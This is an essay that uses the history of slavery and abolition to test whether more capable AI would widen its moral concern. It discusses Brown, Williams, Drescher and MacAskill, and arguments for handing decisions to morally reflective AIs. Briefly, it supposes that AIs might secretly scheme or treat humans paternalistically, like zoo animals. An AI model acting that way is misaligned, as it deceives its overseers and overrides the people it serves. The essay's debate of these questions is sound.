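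Sumner also suggests that an unaligned AI would probably have better ethics than an aligned one. If Nazis built an AI and gave it their values, it would persecute Jews, but he thinks that if they failed to align it, it would feel more empathy for Jews than they did. The same argument could apply to an AI built by Virginia planters in 1830, which would have defended slavery if it had their values. One drawback of alignment is that it preserves the moral mistakes of whoever does the aligning, and we are probably making some too.

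An AI that fails to acquire Nazi values doesn't necessarily acquire kind ones. If the Nazis accidentally built a paperclip maximiser, it would kill Jews along with everyone else, without any particular hostility towards them. McCluskey thinks Sumner is partly right, but that the result probably depends on whether a wiser AI could find contradictions in the Nazi moral system. Some Nazi beliefs about Jews were false, and an intelligent AI might drop them. But a bare preference for Germans over everyone else is not a factual belief, so more accurate information would not remove it.

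McCluskey also notes that Sumner mainly argues against people who are highly confident of doom. He thinks uncertainty about the moral trend should bring a sensible person's estimate of doom below 90%. To get it down to 50% or lower, he says, you would have to look at which goals developers are likely to train AIs to follow.

### Moral truth and the AI's makers

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, shares Sumner's worry about preserving our present mistakes, but he thinks there probably are moral truths for an AI to find. In 2023 he argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find them and act on them. He used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday, although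 he knows how much it will hurt and will mind it as much as anyone on the day. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a fully rational person would lose this indifference. In the same way, he argues, a machine millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

Parfit's man, however, isn't missing any information. He has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, and he can plan his week. If his preference is irrational, better prediction and planning would not correct it, and those are the skills Bostrom means by "intelligence". Bentham's Bulldog replies that a superintelligence would be good at reasoning in general. It would work out truths of mathematics and logic that nobody can observe, so he expects it to work out moral truths as well. But mathematical errors would make an AI's plans fail, while caring only about paperclips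 would not. Bentham's Bulldog was not certain of his argument, and gave the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds. He put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 8%.

In his 2026 essay, written while he was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, he argues that humanity should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, and that these AIs should change their values in response to moral arguments. One reason he gives is that nearly every past society oppressed people or waged needless wars, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no serious moral mistakes. If the ancient Egyptians had fixed their values for all time, we would now think it a disaster. He worries that we could do the same by building AIs that permanently enforce twenty-first-century values.

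He sets conditions on the handover. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming. They should be good at philosophy, have stable preferences and be intelligent enough for the decisions they will make. They should also be unwilling to lock in their current values, and should first have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company. He says it would be "extremely bad" to give a misaligned AI control of the world, and potentially disastrous to give it to an AI that had reflected in some arbitrary way.

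Most of his case therefore depends on how developers build the AI. He expects AIs to be more virtuous than people because developers can aim at virtue, whereas evolution did not. An AI's interest in moral truth and its openness to changing its mind would also have to come from its design or training. His points about competence depend less on the developers' moral aims, since any superintelligence would think faster than people and know more about the consequences of a decision, which would make it better at carrying out a good plan or a bad one. His claims about past societies and about whether moral truths exist don't depend on the AI.

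The 2026 essay also gives a reason to doubt the 2023 argument. Bentham's Bulldog now says that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, which he counts against leaving people in charge with AIs as their advisers. If people so often fail to act on a moral conclusion, reasoning alone doesn't reliably motivate them, and a machine would need some other source of motivation. He would supply it by building AIs that care about doing what is right. Once developers can do that reliably, we no longer need the history of abolition as evidence that a superintelligence will be kind.

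It would also be hard to check whether an AI had met his conditions. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers in Aristotle's Athens might have given high marks to an AI that defended natural slavery. He also suggests that governments could require the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before handing over power, so that no company could use its own AI to impose its narrow values. This might well help to prevent a power grab, but the AIs' agreement would be less useful as evidence that the plan was morally right, because AIs that learned from much the same human writing could share the same mistakes.

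### Cooperation that leaves people out

In his reply to Sumner, McCluskey divides the optimistic forecast into two claims. The first is that the beings who come to dominate the world will cooperate with one another, partly because their ethics is at least as advanced as ours. He gives this a probability of more than 90%. The second is that they will also cooperate with humans, and he finds the evidence for that much less reassuring.

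Slaveholding societies show that the first claim can hold where the second fails. The merchants of eighteenth-century Liverpool honoured contracts, extended credit and insured each other's ships, some of which carried enslaved Africans. Their cooperation made the slave trade more efficient. Hall's points about reputation and long lives likewise support the first claim, because they give an AI reasons to deal honestly with others that can help or harm it. He intends his argument from trade to support the second, but it works only while an AI gains more by trading with people than by taking what they have.

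McCluskey also doubts that the history of the moral circle can support the second claim. Economists can measure the benefits of cooperation with fairly objective figures such as national income and life expectancy, but we judge changes in the moral circle by our current standards. The trend would therefore look like progress even if we had only been following fashions. He also doesn't think every change has been for the better. During his lifetime, parents have increasingly stopped children from wandering on their own, treating them like zoo animals whose keepers value safety above happiness. He can easily imagine an AI treating people that way.

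He thinks the moral circle has grown mostly because people weighed gains and losses, and that principled altruism has had only a modest influence. He suggests looking at how we treat cats and chickens, whose minds are very different from ours. It seems to him that people have not treated them better as human intelligence has risen, but that greater wealth has made a slight difference. He says most people know that factory farming raises ethical problems, and that what they do about it depends mainly on how much they would have to give up.

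This gives some grounds for hope, because a superintelligence might be very rich. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans could keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe, and the AIs would give up very little by this. But they would still have to care about people at least a little, or have some other reason to leave us alone. McCluskey expects our place in the moral circle to depend on hard-to-predict factors such as how burdensome it is for AIs to deal with us and whether they have altruistic goals that apply to us.

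## The case that abolition was a historical accident

People in many slaveholding societies disliked slavery, yet until the 1780s nobody built a lasting national movement to abolish it. If better reasoning ended slavery, it is hard to see why it took so long. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown (2006) thinks we should normally expect inaction, and that what needs explaining is why some people in Britain eventually acted. In *Moral Capital*, he rejects explanations based on economic forces or middle-class humanitarianism. He argues that the American Revolution changed how the British thought about their nation and empire, which gave them a reason to act on a dislike they already had.

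### From dislike to a movement

Brown told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that he eats a lot of meat although he considers it ethically indefensible. He also walks past homeless people on cold mornings in New York, thinks it shouldn't be this way, and goes to work. He thinks most eighteenth-century Britons who learned about the slave trade were likewise horrified but did nothing.

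Earlier critics had mostly attacked particular practices. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish crown's right to enslave conquered Native Americans. Muslim revival movements in West Africa tried to stop traders from selling Muslims to Christians on the coast, but did not object to slavery itself. Even being enslaved didn't always turn people against slavery. Brown mentions princes from what is now Nigeria who traded in slaves, were seized by other traders and taken across the Atlantic, and went back to slave trading when they got home.

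The Quakers of Pennsylvania and its neighbours were the first community to reject slaveholding consistently. They had no priesthood that could silence dissenters. Enslaved people were usually only 5% to 10% of the population there, so Quakers could give up slavery without overturning their whole society. In Barbados, where sugar planters depended on slavery, the Quakers never became important abolitionists. Even in Pennsylvania, the Quakers' first aim was to recover the strictness of their founders and settle what being a Quaker required. When they asked London's Quakers to lobby Parliament, the wealthy and well-connected ones wanted to avoid controversy.

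Brown thinks that the quarrel between Britain and its American colonies took the issue beyond the Quakers. Colonists who opposed Parliament's taxes appealed to natural rights, because Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution and appealing to British rights didn't help them. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker who sent pamphlets throughout the colonies and England, asked about the natural rights of the enslaved. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. According to Brown, neither side meant to free anyone, but they had begun to treat slavery as somebody's fault, when most people had previously seen it as the way the world worked. People could then show good character by opposing it.

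Opposing the slave trade became useful to the British after they lost the American war in 1783. Some of the elite wondered what had gone wrong with the empire, and the cause let Britain present itself as more virtuous than the slaveholding republic that had just left it. According to the historian Wyman-McCarthy's summary of Brown's account in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, evangelicals also hoped the cause would make piety fashionable, and Quakers wanted it to strengthen their identity as a denomination.

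In May 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. One of the three non-Quakers was Thomas Clarkson, who was in his twenties. Brown considers him the most important person in the story because he was the first to think of a national public campaign, and he worked on it until it succeeded. Within months, more than 10,000 people in Manchester had signed a petition. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, in a country of about ten million people. The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled, and fear of the French Revolution then silenced the campaign for a decade.

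Both abolitionist victories depended on political changes that had little to do with slavery. The ministry that banned the trade in 1807 had come to office for other reasons and lasted about a year. The Reform Act of 1832 widened the right to vote and brought in a House of Commons much friendlier to abolitionists, who sent it petitions with more than a million signatures the following year. Brown nevertheless thinks that starting a campaign was the improbable step, and that a law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely once a campaign existed.

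The petitions make even that step look less improbable. A dozen men could not have won 390,000 signatures in five years unless many people already agreed with them, and if this committee had never met, another might have won the same support. Brown replies that signing was easy, since the slaves and nearly all the plantations were overseas. A man in Nottingham who signed a petition took an admirable moral stand and gave up nothing. Some people did make a small sacrifice by refusing to buy slave-grown sugar.

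### An empire that kept its colonies

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown says that if Parliament and the colonists had settled their dispute in 1775, the political elite would not have split and nobody would have gained by blaming anyone for slavery. Everyone but the enslaved benefited from keeping quiet. The British government would also have had good reason to leave the subject alone. The colonists had rebelled over the Tea Act even though it lowered the duty on tea, and they would have been far angrier about rules on how to treat their slaves. Planters from Virginia and South Carolina would have joined the Caribbean planters in lobbying Parliament.

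Brown thinks some northern colonies, particularly Massachusetts, might have outlawed slaveholding anyway. But he believes that without British power behind abolition, slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. He says no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force.

He has stated his conclusion more strongly in some interviews than in others. He told 80,000 Hours that, given the world of the eighteenth century, the changes of the nineteenth were "very unlikely". In the Asterisk interview he declined to call today's consensus against slavery unlikely or highly contingent, and said only that it was not a natural product of modernisation. He added that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one.

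Brown also gives more weight to new ideas than he did in 2006. Lawyers had long justified slavery by saying that captors in a just war could have killed their prisoners but had spared them. By the mid-eighteenth century, educated people had begun to treat this as a convenient fiction. They also came to admire strong feeling as a moral response. Both changes began before the Revolution, and in the first, people noticed that an argument was bad. If the empire had kept its colonies, both changes would have continued to work against slavery, perhaps very slowly.

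### MacAskill and his critics

The philosopher William MacAskill brought Brown's argument to a much wider audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which argues that people alive now can affect the values of the very distant future. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the book, he asks whether abolition was like electricity, which people were almost certain to use once they had the idea, or like the necktie, which men wear all over the world but could easily have done without.

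MacAskill considers the view of the historian David Eltis that liberal thought made abolition very likely, because anyone who believed in equal rights was under pressure to be consistent. He answers that people can tolerate inconsistency for a very long time. For example, cruelty to dogs causes an outcry in countries that kill billions of animals in factory farms. Liberal states have also accepted other kinds of forced labour. The United States conscripted men for the Vietnam War, and from 1901 Mississippi ran a prison farm where convicts picked cotton under threat of the whip.

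MacAskill quotes Brown's judgement that the British movement was "a historical accident", but he sees merit in both views and concludes that the modern world could have had widespread legal slavery. In remarks quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, he says that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent. This matters to him because he fears that advanced AI could fix in place whatever values are dominant when it arrives. He would have less to fear if values were going to converge on the right ones anyway.

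Historians mostly agree with him that abolition was not inevitable, and Wyman-McCarthy says almost all current scholarship at least implies this. But this is a weak claim, since even an event with a 95% probability isn't inevitable. Wyman-McCarthy also notes that Brown stresses the unusual moment after the American war, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. If Brown is right, even very determined activists might have failed a generation earlier.

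Plant (2023), reviewing MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have happened. He points to the movements for women's rights, gay rights and animal rights, in which many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time. He guesses that without their pioneers, such movements would have come at most decades later. But Brown traces the nineteenth-century women's rights movement directly to the antislavery campaign, and thinks that the American civil rights movement later made gay rights more likely. If Brown is right, Plant's examples may be later effects of the same accident that led to abolition.

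Other critics object that MacAskill leaves out some causes of abolition. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that he writes about moral pioneers and neglects revolution, war and the payments to slave owners. MacAskill dwells on Benjamin Lay, an eccentric Quaker who staged protests against slaveholders in the early eighteenth century, but not on Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolt in Saint-Domingue, or on Abraham Lincoln. *What We Owe the Past* objects that MacAskill dismisses Eric Williams's economic explanation of abolition too quickly. It adds that he cites the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn considered his findings consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis.

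These omissions weaken the idea that a few people's moral convictions brought about abolition. Abolition could still have been contingent, since the wars and revolts could also have turned out differently.

### Date, place and whether slavery would have ended at all

Calling abolition contingent could mean that it might have happened at another time, that it might have started in another country, or that it might never have happened. The evidence for the first claim is very good, since abolition would have come later if the ministry of 1806 had not taken office or if Parliament had resisted reform for another decade. The evidence for the second is fairly good, because American Quakers were ahead of British ones, and French thinkers such as Montesquieu and Condorcet had also attacked slavery. It is far harder to show that slavery would otherwise have survived for good.

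Whether slavery would ever have ended matters a great deal to a forecast about AI, because a permanent slave society with modern science would be a direct counterexample to the claim that capability widens moral concern. It makes almost no difference where abolition began. If reasoning leads any sufficiently capable society to reject slavery, either Britain or France could have done so first without changing the forecast.

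Plant generously supposes that the abolitionists made slavery end 300 years sooner than it otherwise would have, and says that this is still a short time for someone who wants to influence the next million years. But the delay matters for this question, because 300 years after Britain's act of 1833 is 2133. If slavery could have lasted until then, a society with electricity, computers and spacecraft could have kept slaves. Reasoning might have ended slavery eventually, but you could not have predicted its end from how capable people were.

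A forecast about machines also depends on how long "eventually" is. A machine that thinks thousands of times faster than people might get through 300 years of moral argument in weeks. But if abolition was delayed because it had to wait for a war or a change of government, faster thinking would not shorten that kind of delay. A powerful AI might also do irreversible harm before it had finished reflecting.

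### Bans that owed nothing to Britain

80,000 Hours argues in the introduction to its interview with Brown that there is strong evidence that opposition to slavery was contingent, because a persistent effort to ban it got under way only once in history. This inference is weaker if other societies turned against slavery independently, and several may have.

Wang Mang seized the Chinese throne in AD 9 and soon banned the sale of land and private slaves. In his edict, he complained that traders kept people in pens like cattle and horses, and he cited a classical saying that human beings are the noblest of creatures. This moral objection owed nothing to Christianity or the European Enlightenment. But Wang Mang also wanted to weaken the great landowning families. His ban did not free existing slaves, he repealed it within about three years, and his government later enslaved large numbers of people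 for breaking its coinage laws.

In Japan, the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi objected in 1587 to Portuguese merchants shipping Japanese people abroad as slaves, and around 1590 he banned buying and selling people. He mainly wanted to limit foreign influence and keep peasants on the land, where they grew food and paid taxes. His armies invaded Korea in 1592 and carried off tens of thousands of captives, some of whom became slaves. His edicts, like the West African revivals, protected his own people without condemning slavery in general.

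In the 1720s the Yongzheng emperor of China abolished the hereditary "mean" status of several despised groups, including families of musicians and some bound servants. He spoke of giving these people a chance to reform themselves, but he was also trying to hold all his subjects to one standard of conduct. Private owners kept their bondservants, and China did not finally abolish slavery until 1909, though some accounts describe the emperor's reform as an abolition of slavery.

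Schliesser also cites the many cultures that did without slavery. David Graeber and David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* that foragers in what is now northern California deliberately rejected the slaveholding of peoples further up the Pacific coast. If so, people can come to oppose slavery without the influence of British abolitionists. This lends some support to moral convergence, but not to the idea that capability drives it, because the Californians were no richer or more learned than their neighbours.

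Haiti is the clearest exception to Brown's claim that no country acted independently of Britain. British troops invaded Saint-Domingue in 1793 and fought for five years to take the colony and preserve slavery there. But the revolt succeeded because enslaved people wanted to be free, so it is not evidence that powerful agents become kinder to those under their control.

Moral objection therefore played some part in Wang Mang's ban, perhaps some part in the Californians' customs, and at most a small part in the Japanese and later Chinese measures. None of these cases produced a movement that condemned slavery everywhere. People who expect convergence can answer that these societies were not yet capable enough, but that answer would be more convincing if they had said in advance how much capability was enough.

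### Reversals

If capable societies tend towards abolition, they should rarely reverse it, but France did. Its revolutionary government abolished slavery in the colonies in 1794, partly to keep the loyalty of the rebels in Saint-Domingue against Britain and Spain. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, and his troops enforced the decision in Guadeloupe against fierce resistance. France had already heard the arguments against slavery, yet it did not abolish it for good until 1848.

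In the twentieth century, industrial states with large scientific establishments adopted forced labour on an enormous scale. According to MacAskill, Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers, three-quarters of them civilians, and at the peak they made up about a quarter of the workforce. He puts the Soviet peak at about six million in 1946, or 8% of the working population. These people were not chattel slaves, but the distinction would have meant little to someone the SS rented out to a factory and starved to death. The Allied armies ended forced labour in Germany, so it might have continued if they had lost the war.

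The International Labour Organization estimated that 49.6 million people, about six in every thousand, were in modern slavery in 2021. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. This definition is much wider than chattel slavery, so the total is not directly comparable with the number of people enslaved in 1800. Almost all of today's exploiters have to hide what they do or call it something else, and no government openly defends the ownership of people. The legal change has therefore lasted. But changes in the law and in what people will say publicly are weaker evidence of wider moral concern than a change in how they treat people they could exploit.

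### One trial or many

Slavery is now illegal in all of the world's nearly 200 countries, but many of them copied Britain or gave in to British pressure rather than reaching that conclusion independently. Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolition society after he visited London and met Clarkson. Denmark decided to end its slave trade in 1792, before Britain did, partly because its government expected Britain to act soon. Brazil passed an effective ban on its slave trade in 1850, after British warships had entered its harbours to seize slave ships. Brown thinks that Portugal, France and the Netherlands would probably have had no domestic movement against their slave trades without British pressure.

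An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that, if moral convergence is true, a capable society has a 0.9 probability of abolishing slavery by a certain date. If abolition is contingent, the probability is only 0.3. Each independent abolition is then three times as likely under convergence as under contingency. If five societies abolish slavery independently, you multiply the ratios:

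(0.9 ÷ 0.3)⁵ = 3⁵ = 243

The evidence favours convergence by 243 to 1. Suppose instead that one society abolishes slavery and then persuades or forces the other four to follow. If the four would have followed just as readily whichever view was true, their abolitions aren't evidence for either view. Only the first abolition counts, and the evidence favours convergence by 3 to 1.

Whether the cases were independent or copied could easily decide the question. Someone who starts out thinking contingency ten times as likely as convergence would be about 96% confident of convergence after five independent cases, but only about 23% confident after one case and four copies.

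A copy may still carry a little information, because people who hear an argument from abroad may be somewhat more likely to accept it if it is a good one. If each copier follows with a probability of 0.95 under convergence and 0.85 under contingency, the four copies raise the ratio from 3 to about 4.7. They would raise it by less if the copiers were coerced, for example by a foreign gunboat in the harbour.

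The calculation also leaves out capable societies that did not abolish slavery. On the same invented numbers, a capable society has a 0.1 probability of failing to abolish slavery under convergence and 0.7 under contingency, so each failure favours contingency by 7 to 1. One failure would more than cancel one success. Rome and Song China could be excluded as not capable enough, but if the standard is so high that only Britain around 1800 had met it, only one trial remains.

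### An idea that starts by accident

Believers in convergence have a good reply, which is that an idea can begin by accident and still win everywhere because it is right. Edward Jenner happened to live among dairy farmers who thought that cowpox protected them from smallpox, but many countries copied his vaccine because it worked, not because it was fashionable. Similarly, Britain's quarrel with its colonies may only have determined who would be first to act on a truth that others accepted once they had to think about it.

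If this reply is right, abolition should survive when the pressure behind it is gone, and it mostly has. Countries that won independence from Britain threw out much of what it had imposed, but none brought back legal slavery. Huemer's idea that people approach moral truth in small steps, with a few reformers ahead of the rest, fits this pattern well.

However, bad laws can last too. Britain also exported laws against sex between men, which many former colonies kept for decades after independence and some still have. A country can keep an imported law out of habit or to please its neighbours, so a law's survival is only modest evidence that it is right. The American South is also a difficult case for the reply. In the 1780s, many of its leaders called slavery a regrettable inheritance. By the 1830s, after decades of hearing the case against it, politicians such as John C. Calhoun called it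 a positive good.

If the reply is correct, it should reassure us more about language models than about machines that develop without human writing. Language models learn from human writing, which includes the case against slavery, so they would not need an event like the American Revolution to draw their attention to it. The other machines would have to find the case for themselves. But on Brown's account, many people knew that slavery was wrong long before any of them organised to stop it. They lacked a reason to act that fitted with the other things they wanted, and a machine that had learned every abolitionist argument could lack one too.

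## The case that economic interest and resistance ended slavery

Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, thought economic interest finally led Britain to abolish slavery. His *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) argued that Britain gave up the slave trade, and later slavery, because its Caribbean colonies were no longer worth protecting. It also argued that profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution. People still call these two claims "the Williams thesis".

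### A declining business or a growing one

Williams dated the islands' decline from the American Revolution, which disrupted their supplies of cheap food and timber. The soil of the older colonies was wearing out, and foreign planters could grow sugar for less. British planters survived because high duties kept foreign sugar out of the British market. Manufacturers had once profited from trading with the planters, but they increasingly wanted free trade and cheap food for their workers, and the planters' privileges obstructed both. Williams also thought the colonies were growing more sugar than they could sell, which made it easier to stop importing slaves in 1807 and to free them in 1833. He allowed that some abolitionists were sincere, but thought they won because powerful people no longer needed the slave trade or slavery.

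He had a good point about Britain's inconsistency. After freeing its own slaves, Britain kept buying cotton grown by slaves in the United States, which still supplied most of the cotton for British mills in 1860.

Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, argued that Britain's slave economy declined after the ban on the slave trade, not before it as Williams had claimed, and that Britain imposed the ban when that economy was at the height of its potential. The title compares the decision to suicide. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, give figures that come partly from Drescher. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806. Both shares were rising. The British West Indies accounted for 21% of Britain's overseas trade between 1803 and 1807, their highest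 share ever. In the 35 years after the ban, their sugar output fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

Historians have mostly sided with Drescher about 1807. Kaufmann and Pape call the decline thesis discredited. After a decade of debate, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books concluded that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's case, but wished he had distinguished more clearly between the colonies' profits and their structural defects. A colony can make absentee owners rich while most of its people live in misery and its economy depends on a single crop.

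Some later work defends narrower versions of Williams's argument. In *West Indian Slavery and British Abolition* (2009), David Beck Ryden argues that a glut of sugar had pushed prices so low by 1807 that many planters were in serious trouble, and that this helped the ban pass. But the war with Napoleon had closed much of the European market, so merchants could expect prices to recover. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson's *Slavery, Capitalism and the Industrial Revolution* (2023) defends the claim that slavery contributed to British industry. If they are right, abolition is harder to explain by economic interest, because Britain was giving up something that had helped make it rich.

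Williams may also be closer to the truth about 1833 than about 1807. By 1833 the colonies mattered less to Britain, so freeing the slaves was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been a generation earlier. But on Drescher's account, the ban on the slave trade had done much to weaken the colonies.

*Eric Williams*, an article on the reception of Williams's book, calls his history simplistic but says that because of it, historians could no longer write about abolition as an isolated moral act. The politics of 1807 support this point. In *Gunboat Abolitionism*, the historian Robin Blackburn notes that Parliament knew the US Congress was likely to end slave imports the following year and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit. Victory at Trafalgar had also removed the threat of a French invasion. These circumstances made abolition easier for Britain to accept, though they did not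 make it profitable.

### What Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. They also estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. Only about 0.14 percentage points of the cost was direct spending on patrols, diplomacy and payments to slave owners. The rest was lost trade, lost customs revenue and higher sugar prices. Estimating those losses requires guessing what would have happened without the campaign, and merchants who could no longer ship slaves could invest elsewhere. The true cost could have been well below 1.8%, but it is hard to find a benefit to set against it. The historian Howard Temperley, quoted on The Victorian Web, thought Britain would have served its interests best by expanding the slave trade and producing more than Cuba and Brazil.

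The £20 million in compensation that Britain granted in 1833 went entirely to slave owners. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), it was about 5% of Britain's annual output, and the government did not finish repaying the money it borrowed until 2015. John Gladstone, the father of a future prime minister, received roughly £100,000 for more than 2,000 people. The enslaved people received nothing and had to keep working unpaid as "apprentices". The compensation was less than owners could have got by selling them at auction, and their unpaid labour made up part of the difference.

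Most abolitionists opposed paying the slave owners because they believed nobody could legitimately own a person. Parliament approved the payments because its members were mostly upper-class and feared setting a precedent against private property. Marginal Revolution takes the payments as a sign of the taxpayers' generosity, but they are at least as good a sign of the owners' influence. Kaufmann and Pape count only twenty to thirty-six reliable votes for the planters in the House of Commons before 1807, while *Capitalism and Slavery revisited* quotes the historian Michael Taylor's view that the planters' lobby "was the establishment". These can both be true, because many members who would not fight for the slave trade itself would still defend the property of their own class.

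The naval patrols are better evidence of a moral motive, because British planters had lost most of their influence by the time the patrols peaked around 1850, when they took up more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. The patrols seized some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the slave trade only modestly until Brazil banned it. Marginal Revolution reports that the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology explained support for the patrols better than anything else.

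Ordinary people also supported abolition against their own interests. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, even though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. So Brown's remark that signing a petition was easy does not apply to everyone who signed.

But the British would sacrifice only so much to oppose slavery. From 1835 to 1846, duties that protected sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then removed the protection after a popular campaign for cheaper sugar. Planters in Brazil and Cuba responded by growing more sugar and buying more slaves, so British shoppers were adding to the slave trade while their navy tried to suppress it. By the late 1840s, traders were shipping over 78,000 people a year from West Africa.

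### When coercion pays

Economists have studied when forcing people to work is profitable. Evsey Domar began *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) with a puzzle about Russia, where landowners bound peasants to the land just as the state was conquering huge areas of thinly settled steppe. He argued that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. If land is free and peasants may leave, they will not work for a landowner for less than they could earn by farming for themselves. The landowner then has no profit to live on unless the law stops the peasants from leaving. Where land is scarce and workers are plentiful, wages fall so low that owning a worker saves little compared with hiring one.

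This explains why Europeans brought slaves to the Americas, where land was plentiful and few settlers wanted to work for others, but not what happened in Europe after the Black Death. The plague killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century and left land plentiful everywhere, yet serfdom declined in the west and later tightened in the east. Domar knew about the western case and concluded that land and labour were not the whole explanation, because landowners also needed a government willing to hold peasants in place.

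Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that can account for both outcomes. An employer chooses how much effort to get from a worker and how much force to use. Force means anything that makes leaving worse for the worker, such as patrols, fences and threats. In simplified form, the employer's expected profit is:

a × (P − w) − C(g), where w = s(a) + u − g

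Here a is the chance that the work succeeds, which rises with effort, P is the value of what the worker produces, and w is the wage for success. The wage has to cover s(a), the reward needed to get that much effort, and u, how well off the worker would be elsewhere. Force, g, lets the employer pay less but costs C(g).

One more unit of force lowers the wage by one, but the employer pays that wage only when the work succeeds, so on average he saves a. He adds force until another unit would cost more than a. So the harder he wants people to work, the more force he uses. When the price of sugar rises, P rises, and planters want more effort and use more force to get it. When workers have better alternatives, u rises and effort becomes more expensive, so employers want less of it and use less force.

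A shortage of workers encourages coercion by making what each worker produces more valuable, but it can also discourage coercion by giving workers somewhere better to go. After the Black Death, peasants in western Europe could often run away to a town or to a rival lord who needed tenants. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and its lords did more to help each other recover runaways.

The Caribbean colonies offer a rough test of whether planters accepted emancipation when it suited their economic interests. Antigua had almost no unused land, so freed people would have to work on the plantations anyway, and its planters skipped the apprenticeship period and freed everyone in 1834. Jamaica, Trinidad and British Guiana had unused land, and large numbers of freed people left the plantations after 1838 to farm for themselves. Planters in Trinidad and British Guiana still wanted unfree workers,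 and they then brought in more than 350,000 people from India on contracts that made leaving a job a crime.

These models explain where coercion is profitable, but they do not show that slavery ended because it became unprofitable. It was mostly still profitable when it ended. In 1860, slaves in the American South were selling for close to their highest prices ever. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no slaveholding society that simply decided to stop.

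### Markets and distant harm

In *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility* (1985), the historian Thomas Haskell instead linked capitalism to abolition by arguing that markets changed what people felt responsible for, even when they had nothing to gain from ending slavery.

Haskell thought that we feel responsible for a distant harm only under certain conditions. Most people know that strangers are starving somewhere, but do not think of themselves as killing them by staying at home. To feel responsible, we must already believe that it is right to help strangers, see ourselves as causally involved in their suffering, know a way to stop it, and find that way so ordinary that failing to use it would seem like a choice. Haskell thought that trade supplied the last three conditions. A merchant who signed contracts, gave credit and waited a year for a ship to return learned to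 keep promises and to think about the remote effects of what he did. By the late eighteenth century, many people had these habits, and slavery began to look like something they were allowing to happen.

A 1791 pamphlet by William Fox shows the kind of thinking Haskell had in mind. Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person on another continent by giving up sugar and rum for 21 months.

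If Haskell is right, his theory gives some support to the claim that capability widened moral concern, because the ability to foresee and control distant effects is a kind of capability. Critics reply that the Dutch were as experienced in long-distance trade as anyone, yet produced hardly any abolitionists and kept slavery in Suriname until 1863. The Liverpool slave merchants were also experts in contracts and credit. Haskell can answer that markets made humanitarian feeling possible without guaranteeing it, but that makes his theory hard to test. It also means that the belief that people should help strangers, which his theory requires, must come from somewhere else, such as religion. A superintelligence could trace the effects of its actions much further than Fox could, but it would need that belief as much as he did.

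### Revolt, flight and enlistment

Enslaved people had the strongest motive to end slavery. They ran away, killed their owners and founded free settlements in the hills and forests. Most large revolts failed. Brown points out that masters in the Americas cut off limbs and severed hamstrings to keep people in fear, and he thinks it extraordinary that anyone rebelled.

Saint-Domingue was the main exception. It was the richest colony in the Americas when the revolt began in 1791, and about half a million enslaved people made up nearly nine-tenths of its population. By August 1793, Spain and Britain were at war with France, and the rebels held much of the north. The French commissioner Léger-Félicité Sonthonax proclaimed freedom in the north that month because he needed the former slaves to fight for France. The government in Paris extended his decision to its other colonies six months later.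 The deputies who voted for it spoke of the rights of man, but an earlier assembly had proclaimed those rights in 1789, and France had left slavery in place until it was losing Saint-Domingue.

Blackburn says that the Haitian revolt and fear of the French Revolution together blocked abolitionist reform in Britain for a time. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded that Haiti pay 150 million francs to compensate the former owners, so the freed people had to pay for their own emancipation.

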